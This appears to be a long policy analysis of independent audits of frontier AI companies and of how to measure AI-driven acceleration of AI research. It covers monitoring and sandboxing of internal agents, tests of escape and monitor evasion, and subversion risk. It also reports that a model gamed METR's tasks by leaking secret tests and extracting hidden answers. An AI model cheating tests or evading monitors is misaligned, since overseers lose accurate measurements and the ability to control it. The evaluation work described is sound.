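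This is a good argument for examining the company, but companies are harder to evaluate than models. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who co-wrote both papers, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. The company matters most for risk, but evaluators can measure it least precisely because they can't rerun a year of management decisions the way they can repeat a test on a model.

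### What each level of audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by defining four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which auditors would use to state how confident they are in their findings. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one system over a few weeks, or at most a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an interface, reads its chain of thought and can switch off its safety filters. She also sees some internal documents and talks to a few key people. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. But she takes most of what she hears on trust, so she can't be expected to find abilities that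 only skilled prompting reveals, or anything the company wants to hide. Brundage and colleagues count an early METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor spends months on the audit and relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself. She repeats a sample of the company's tests to check the reported results. She reads release checklists and records of decisions, interviews staff in several departments, and gets a partial view of the model's internal workings. She also checks that the model she is testing is the one the company has deployed. An audit like this should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still has to assume that the parts she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

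High assurance, or AAL-3, takes years and covers everything the company does. The auditors have full access to the models, including their weights, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track in detail what the company's chips are doing, so that a large secret training run would leave an unexplained gap. Certificates lapse automatically when something important changes. Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment, could still escape the auditors.

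AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to withstand even that. Several independent teams would make surprise inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

For successor models, the step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most. A company could pass an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit while using an undisclosed model to build its next one, because neither audit can reliably detect hidden training runs. The paper still recommends only AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because the higher levels would take longer to become feasible. Assuming significant investment soon, it estimates that AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026, AAL-3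 no earlier than early 2027, and AAL-4 no earlier than late 2027.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 look closest to an AAL-2 audit in length and in the kind of evidence used. But the project mostly addressed one question, how fast AI development was accelerating, while an AAL-2 audit is supposed to cover company practices much more broadly.

The cost estimates may be too low. Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, their AI-assisted analysis alone used roughly $400,000 of credits for running models. That incident left more than a million messages to read, which is probably unusual, but auditors of companies that run thousands of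 agents should still expect to have a lot to read.

### Seven questions for evaluators inside the company

Brundage and colleagues describe how much an audit can establish. Charnock and colleagues deal with the more immediate problem of what a developer and its evaluators have to agree on before anyone is let into the building. They set out seven questions, each with several possible answers, and recommend one:

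1. What should evaluators examine? At a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether the models are aligned.
2. How should they gather information? From live infrastructure, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar risk work or as senior alignment researchers. A developer that refuses a request should give its reasons.
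3. How long should an assessment last? The options are a fixed period, a flexible one or a continuous presence. The paper recommends a continuous presence.
4. When should it take place? Assessments could happen when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events or unannounced. With evaluators permanently on site, the question is mostly what should prompt a closer look, and the paper's answer is a serious incident or a material change.
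5. What terms should govern it? The two sides should settle access, security, independence and legal protection in advance.
6. What should the public learn? The possibilities run from nothing at all to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow rights for the developer to remove sensitive information.
7. Where should a serious finding go? To a senior employee who is formally accountable for the response, then to the board or a similar body if the concern is serious or unresolved. Later on, a government body should hear of the worst cases.

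The choice of subjects partly reflects what evaluators can do now. METR had already shown in March that one person could do useful tests of monitoring in three weeks. Charnock and colleagues want to know three things about monitoring: whether the monitors cover the relevant activity, whether they detect harmful behaviour in it, and whether anyone acts on an alert in time. METR's work covered only the first two. The third matters because even a monitor that catches everything is not much use if its alerts sit in a queue until the training run is over. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the stages at which its system summarises alerts and people review them.

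Restrictions on agents are a backup for when monitoring fails. An evaluator could tell a capable model to try to escape from a real sandbox and see how far it gets. She could also check whether an agent can obtain passwords or computing power that its task doesn't need. Anthropic says only some of its internal agents work in sandboxes, so she would want to know how it decides which ones, and whether engineers follow the rule when they are in a hurry.

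A continuous presence has advantages over fixed visits. Developers often change their monitoring, so a finding from March may be wrong by June. Fixed visits are also hard to plan; the investigation at OpenAI was supposed to take two days on site and took six.

This proposal is in some tension with the January paper, which treats continuous oversight of a company as part of AAL-3, a level of assurance that was not yet feasible. The two can be reconciled because AAL-3 covers everything the company does, while Charnock and colleagues ask for continuous access to only a few important areas. Still, quarterly reports from permanent teams at several developers would be a big jump from METR's visit in March. Where a developer or evaluator can't manage that, Charnock and colleagues accept repeated visits of flexible length, with follow-up after incidents, as an interim arrangement, though they say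 clearly that these would not be as good.

### Should developers have a choice?

In his June essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was hard to know what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

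Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This power would be limited to those four areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could be either civil servants or private firms that the government authorises and inspects.

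Chan and colleagues go further and suggest building the option to shut down high-stakes AI research experiments. Amodei's essay ties the government's power to deployment and release. But blocking a release does little about a model the company has been using for months to write training code and grade its successor. If automated research is a danger in its own right, as the list implies, the test may come too late to prevent it.

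Anthropic's September commitment fills some of that gap for one company. Embedded evaluators would observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Amodei described this as "unilaterally committing". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise, but neither promise gives outsiders the power to stop training or deployment.

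OpenAI's blueprint would give the government less power to intervene than Amodei's essay proposes, but it pays much more attention to what happens inside companies. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US government's testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. The blueprint also proposes that certified outsiders periodically assess "highly capable internal deployments", internal monitoring, security, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI accelerates the development of better AI. A law that combined the blueprint's scope with the power to intervene in Amodei's essay would be considerably tougher than either proposal.

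The two papers that deal most directly with automated research differ on whether developers should have to report figures on it. Chan and colleagues would require companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast capabilities are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Governments would need figures like these to enforce some of the paper's other suggestions, such as a limit on how fast capabilities grow.

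Fist and colleagues ask for much of the same information and a good deal more. They sort it into five categories:

- general capabilities and the science behind them, such as which techniques contribute most to progress;
- capabilities that matter for AI research in particular, from debugging to setting a team's priorities;
- what each company is automating, including how often people review different kinds of task and how far internal models are ahead of public ones;
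- how the company manages the risks, and what incidents it has had;
- the documents that set out how its models are supposed to behave.

They would have Congress require disclosure only for the last two categories. For research figures, they hope employees will press their managers to disclose them and companies will return to their earlier openness. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020. They also think the commercial objections are manageable, since leading companies probably already know most of the general science.

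Companies have no obvious reason to volunteer the remaining figures, which might alarm regulators or help a competitor. A developer that was automating quickly would have the most reason to withhold them. Fist and colleagues do not give a specific reason for stopping short of a mandate, though they say in general that policies should impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small, and should not create a regulator that is likely to be misused. As an alternative, they want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and to send employees into frontier developers to learn about major research projects, internal use and attitudes to risk. Officials could learn a lot this way without anything being published, but everyone else would have to rely on what those officials chose to pass on.

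### Disclosure tells evaluators where to look

In April 2026, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues tried to specify, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, what a developer should report about the models it uses itself. They include any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the infrastructure used to build them, whether or not customers can also use it. A definition limited to models customers can't use would miss a public coding assistant that also rewrites its developer's training code.

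The paper groups its questions for developers under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers would say whether the internal model is a variant of a public one, whether agents typically run for seconds, hours or days without anyone steering them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They would also say whether they have tried to make the model fool its monitors, and who may use the model and for what. They would report scores on a few standard tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

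An evaluator needs a complete list of the models doing privileged tasks before she can plan her work. If a developer has six such models and tells her about only two, she could test both perfectly and still be wrong about the company. The list shows her what there is to examine, though it doesn't make anyone safer by itself. It also gives next year's evaluator a record for checking whether the company did what it said it would do.

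Disclosure needs evaluators just as much, because people who see only the published report can't check the records behind it. If a company reported that experts review 95% of changes to its training pipeline (a hypothetical figure), an outsider with access could pick 200 changes at random, look for the reviews, and ask whether a "review" meant an hour of reading or a click on a button.

Some information also should not be published. A detailed account of a monitoring system might help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, evade it. In their April paper, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and sending the details to regulators or trusted third parties. If there are no qualified outsiders to receive those details, they will probably stay inside the company.

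### Missing methods and missing assessors

The most thorough criticism so far is Khan's critique of OpenAI's blueprint. She argues that the duties it lists have to be carried out in sequence, and that steps near the beginning are missing. The blueprint would require companies to evaluate progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) and the risk of losing control, but there is no accepted method for measuring either. It leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, in collaboration with the companies and using measurements they supply. Khan writes that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," so even a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's own idea of danger.

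She has a similar complaint about the assessors. The blueprint requires yearly audits, but she thinks hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI, and building a pool of qualified people would take years. In the meantime, the federal law would displace state laws on the same risks, including some that already work. If Congress displaced those laws first, which is the easier step, the United States could have neither the old rules nor a working replacement.

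The blueprint says that CAISI should take on new responsibilities gradually, and that evaluation before release should become mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. It also calls for grants to help new assessment organisations get started. These measures deal reasonably well with the worry about overloading CAISI. They are less reassuring about the gap between state and federal rules, because the blueprint would displace state law once the federal framework is "in place", which could be years before anyone is able to carry it out.

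Khan suggests a simpler route, in which the government assesses the companies itself. The US government accredits private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are far too many services for officials to check. That reason hardly applies to roughly five frontier developers, and a government team would not depend on fees from the companies it judged. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. They would add a national body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Khan's proposal looks better for the next year or two, if the government can hire the people. That is far from certain, as she acknowledges, because the same experts can earn much more at the companies.

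The complaint about measurement applies to some of the other proposals too. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the extent of automation, but Anthropic's figure of 26% depends on its own definition and on ratings by its own models. Another company could use a different definition and report a number that looks comparable but isn't. Amodei's test for dangerous automated research would need an agreed threshold, which does not exist. To supply the missing thresholds, Fist and colleagues ask CAISI to draw up guidelines on unacceptable risk in advance, with input from companies and independent evaluators.

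Charnock and colleagues' September proposal depends much less on what one believes about recursive self-improvement. An evaluator who gets an agent past a monitor or finds a way out of a sandbox has found a real problem either way. That seems a good reason to begin with monitoring and restrictions. Their third area, model alignment, is harder to evaluate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much about a model outside the settings where researchers tested it.

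Voluntary schemes have drawn a different objection. Tom's Guide notes that companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, weeks after both had endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

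## Measuring how far a model speeds up work on its successor

Amodei's test for dangerous automated research and the duty in OpenAI's blueprint to assess recursive self-improvement both depend on knowing how much AI speeds up AI development. Companies and researchers already publish plenty of figures, but many measure something slightly different, and a reader who mixes them up can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

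### Four quantities

- Capability on research tasks is what a model can do when an evaluator gives it a piece of research or engineering. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is an example.
- The share of work is how much of a company's research and engineering AI does in practice. Anthropic's figure of 26% belongs here.
- The speed-up is how many times faster development goes with AI assistance than it would go without it.
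- The rate of capability progress is how quickly new models improve on old ones, whatever the cause.

Any of these can rise while the others stay the same. A model might be able to repair a training run but lack permission to do so. It might write most of a company's code even though coding was never what slowed the research. If AI doubled researchers' speed, models might still improve much less than twice as fast, because experiments would have to wait for chips. A company can also make faster progress without any help from AI, by buying more chips.

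People often talk about "productivity" without saying which of these they mean. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic's research staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one precise version of that claim, a fourfold "serial labor acceleration", which would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay calls this very unlikely. Someone who reports a fourfold gain may well be thinking only of coding.

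Totals can mislead too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total could make the total grow faster even if neither company did. An industry-wide average of model scores could mislead in the same way.

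### From the share of work to the speed-up

A simple formula links the share of work to the speed-up. It is a form of Amdahl's law, the rule behind one of the pictures of automation in Toner and colleagues' workshop report:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the speed-up of the whole process, p is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that share gets done. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours. If AI speeds up 26 hours of that work tenfold, that part takes 2.6 hours and the rest still takes 74. The project now takes 76.6 hours, so the speed-up is 100 / 76.6, or about 1.3. If AI speeds up 80 hours of the work tenfold, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, and the speed-up is about 3.6.

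| Share of work accelerated (p) | Speed-up if that share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The work that AI does not do soon limits the overall speed-up. Even if AI did half of the work instantly, the project would only go twice as fast. But when AI works ten times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the project's speed. A company that automates at a steady rate could therefore see little speed-up for a long time, followed by a large and sudden one.

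The values 0.26 and 0.8 resemble Anthropic's published figures for the share of work that Claude "leads" and the share of code it writes, but neither figure is p. In the formula, p is a share of the working time that people needed before they had AI. Suppose that engineers used to spend 30% of their time writing code (a made-up number) and Claude now writes 80% of it. Then p is 0.24, and a tenfold gain on that part gives a speed-up of about 1.3, not the 3.6 that p = 0.8 would give. Using 26% as p would understate the speed-up, because it leaves out all the work that a person leads and Claude helps with.

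The formula is exact only if the tasks follow one after another, the mix of tasks stays the same, AI's work is as good as the work it replaces, and nobody has to check it. For example, if a ten-hour task now takes one hour of AI work and two hours of human review, s is about 3.3 instead of 10, and with p at 0.8 the overall speed-up falls from 3.6 to about 2.3. The time experiments spend running on chips also belongs in the part that AI does not accelerate, and researchers who think only about their own working day will tend to leave it out.

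The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because people change how they work when part of the work becomes much faster. A researcher who can get code almost instantly might try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. A reader commenting on an essay by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates the limit if people couldn't change how they work in this way. If half of the work was not coding, and every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, so either they changed how they worked or coding had taken up far more than half of their time. Their research did not necessarily go eight times as fast, because a company may test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before, according to a comment in the same discussion.

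### Fourteen measures, and who could collect them

No single metric captures all this, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen that make up for each other's weaknesses. Some track how far automation has gone and how fast AI is progressing. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen the gap by producing more code than people can read, or narrow it by helping them check it.

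| Metric | What it records | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or picking an idea to test | Outsiders with access to the model |
| 2. Comparison trials | How people, AI, and people with AI perform on the same tasks | Outsiders, at some expense |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | The share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's oversight catches | Insiders or embedded evaluators |
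| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendencies such as sabotage and cheating | Outsiders with access to the model |
| 5. Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given score | Outsiders roughly, insiders precisely |
| 6. Staff surveys | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps | Insiders or embedded evaluators |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices about research priorities, training runs and deployment | Insiders or embedded evaluators |
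| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from time-tracking software | Insiders or embedded evaluators |
| 9. Defect rates | The share of AI-made code and analysis with faults, by level of oversight | Insiders or embedded evaluators |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Insiders or embedded evaluators |
| 11. Headcount and performance | The number and seniority of researchers, and how widely their output varies | Outsiders roughly, insiders precisely |
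| 12. Use of computing | How the company divides its computing between research activities | Outsiders roughly, insiders precisely |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | Insiders or embedded evaluators |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without a person's approval | Insiders or embedded evaluators |

Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. The other entries in the last column follow from the data each metric needs. Eight of the fourteen metrics need somebody inside the company. Outsiders could write the survey questions and the time-tracking software, but only the company can get its staff to use them.

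Chan and colleagues think a company could report some of the inside metrics (headcount, computing and capital share) fairly easily, since it mostly has the figures already. Defect rates take the most effort, because someone has to label each piece of AI-made work, record how closely a person reviewed it, and check later for what broke. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect sensitive figures, such as capital share and subversion incidents, in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals.

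None of the fourteen directly measures the speed-up. Time tracking comes closest to supplying the missing parts of the formula. Records from before and after a team adopted AI would show which activities shrank (giving p and s) and how many hours of review replaced them. An embedded evaluator could then compare review time with the defect rate. If review time fell while defects rose, part of the apparent speed-up would come from taking less care. Chan and colleagues worry most about a similar combination, in which AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the faults in its work increase.

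### A capability test that did not settle the question

Research tests, the first metric, are the easiest for outsiders to run, but their results are no longer always usable. METR found this in June 2026 when it ran its standard set of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a version without the usual safeguards, and let it read the model's chain of thought.

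GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

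METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon then depended almost entirely on how it marked those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Marking a cheating attempt as a success implies that the model could have solved the task honestly, and marking it as a failure implies that it could not have, though a capable model may cheat simply because cheating is quicker. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval became extremely wide.

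METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an external evaluation that relies on the developer's scores is much less independent than it appears.

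*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on publicly available models, says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic has the same problem with its internal tests. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models score too high for the tests to register an improvement.

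### Asking people, and testing them

An evaluator that is running out of tests for a model might study the model's users instead. Surveys are a cheap way to do this. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimated how much AI had helped them. An early look at what the most enthusiastic respondents had published also suggested that they were overstating their gains.

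A randomised trial avoids this problem in principle by randomly assigning whether a developer may use AI on each task. METR began its second such trial in August 2025, with 10 developers from an earlier study and 47 new ones. The estimated speed-up for the new developers was only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. METR (2026) reported this the following February but considered the figure unreliable, because selection had distorted the sample and the missing developers and tasks could have had much larger speed-ups. Developers who gain a lot from AI have a reason to avoid an experiment that may stop them using it. This selection effect gets worse as AI becomes more useful, and METR began redesigning the study.

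### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators had test scores that depended on how the tests were marked, surveys that they distrusted and a trial that the keenest AI users avoided. At Anthropic, METR instead looked at how fast the company's models were improving, then asked how much of any change in that pace was due to AI.

METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list of what it could see. It included:

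- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and in reinforcement learning;
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances;
- computing used for training in many areas, and spending on running AI agents;
- surveys of how much AI helped each team, and counts of code;
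- internal documents on research that AI had done by itself.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. The two Anthropic researchers who, in METR's view, knew most about measuring acceleration met often with its team and collected data for it. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The inside metrics require roughly this kind of access, and METR had data on several of them, including staff surveys, headcount and computing.

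The main calculation in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer summary, that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

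METR's overall judgment was a little more cautious. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Team members did not all agree, according to NDTV.

This is a rate of capability progress, the fourth of the quantities above. To derive a speed-up from that rate, METR had to work out why it had changed. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that figure substantially uncertain. It also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

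These figures imply a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times from the increase in AI help. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without that extra help would be about 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is roughly 1.7. The speed-up compared with having no AI at all would be somewhat higher, because researchers were already getting some help from AI in 2024 and 2025.

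Anthropic's 26% can't explain a speed-up of that size by itself. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the formula would give no more than 1.4. But METR heard in its interviews that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, not from work that AI did alone. Assistance that halves the time needed for 80% of the work gives 1.7, so the two findings are quite consistent. They also suggest that an evaluator who counts only autonomous work would miss most of the acceleration.

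Staff gave far higher numbers in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the company's. Under the formula, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would double the overall speed, so the polls don't strictly contradict METR's estimate, but they add little support to it.

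METR also found no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months, and saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed data came in. Mowshowitz goes much further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but one year of faster progress is weak evidence for that.

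### Anthropic's own numbers, and the unreleased models

Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before. In September it released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later estimate, in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR explained that its own estimate of 1.9 was higher because METR had data on new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The September figure is a minimum and METR's is a central estimate, so the two don't conflict, but someone who read only the September card would probably have assumed a smaller speed-up.

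The unreleased models raised the average, and they also bear on whether progress sped up or only jumped once. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend when Anthropic announced it in the spring. From public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace from a higher starting point. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have caused such a jump by using unusually large amounts of computing, since Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new tier of larger models, and that later models might fall back towards a slower pace.

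A single jump can't be distinguished from a lasting acceleration until more models arrive. If Mythos Preview was a single jump, the next few models should lie on a line parallel to the old trend, but if progress had sped up, they should lie on a steeper line. METR's scores for the three unreleased models continued the steeper line. Outsiders could not have known this from public models. Because models are released some months after they are trained, a public trend always lags, and it lags most when progress is fastest.

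### Doubts about the estimate

The index may overstate how quickly models are improving at research. Before METR's study, Forecasting AI Futures warned that Anthropic might tune its models to the tests it uses internally, which would make Anthropic's version of the index rise faster than Epoch's independent one. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that models may be improving faster at those than at the rest of research. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", a qualification that most headlines left out.

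METR's estimate also depends on how the data are analysed, and Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable methods. The confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, because it covers only chance variation under a single method. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Forecasting AI Futures raised the opposite concern about benchmark tuning, and the published evidence is not enough to choose between them.

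The baseline could also be wrong. METR concedes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. That would weaken the case that AI is the cause, though the recent pace would be just as fast.

Attributing the faster pace to AI is the weakest step. METR ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute, and found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But self-reports have been so unreliable that these responses would also be consistent with a speed-up of 1.3 times or 4 times. Others can't easily redo the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

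In METR's favour, its team does not seem to have set out to find this result. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic, which has access to all the data, did not dispute the conclusion. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. It seems fairly safe to say that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before on the tasks in the index. It is a reasonable best guess that they were improving about twice as fast, and an informed opinion that this was mostly because of AI.

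### When is twice as fast?

That uncertainty matters more because Anthropic judges its own acceleration against a factor of two. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

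METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded only that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said more bluntly that, from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

To show that a developer has reached a sustained twofold acceleration, an evaluator needs to settle several questions, including what baseline to measure against. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while the August report, as Benzinga describes it, compared it with how fast the company would work without AI. By the rough calculation above, a pace of 2 on METR's comparison corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.7, or somewhat more, on the August report's. The same data could therefore put a company past the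 twofold threshold on one definition and short of it on the other.

The evaluator needs a scale on which a point means the same amount of progress at the top as at the bottom, and tests that models have not yet saturated. She also has to decide how long an acceleration must last to be "sustained". If a company finishes a model every two months, half a year gives her only three new scores, which is not many for fitting a line. But if the pace of progress really has doubled, waiting those six months to be certain means waiting through as much change as a year used to bring.

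Evaluators should look for partial speedups as well as full automation. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. A model could fail every test of whether it can replace a researcher even though its assistance had more than doubled the company's pace of research.

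Finally, someone has to decide what to do when the interval includes the threshold of two, as METR's 1.5 to 2.8 does. Anthropic would have triggered a rule that applied as soon as the evaluator could no longer exclude two, but not one that applied only once the whole interval was above two. The second rule spares developers false alarms, but it also rewards imprecise data, because a wider interval is more likely to extend below two. Under either rule, the developer would need to fix the index, the baseline and the period before the next scores come in. METR's alternative analyses ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that chose its method afterwards could probably find a defensible one that put the result on the side of two it preferred.

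## Assessing whether a model would act against its developer

To judge whether a company can trust the models that do its research, an evaluator has to work out the worst thing a model might plausibly do during internal use, given its permissions and the monitoring around it. The main concern is subversion, which is covert action by a model against its developer's intentions, including action that affects its successors. An estimate of how much AI speeds up the research provides little evidence of whether the models can be trusted.

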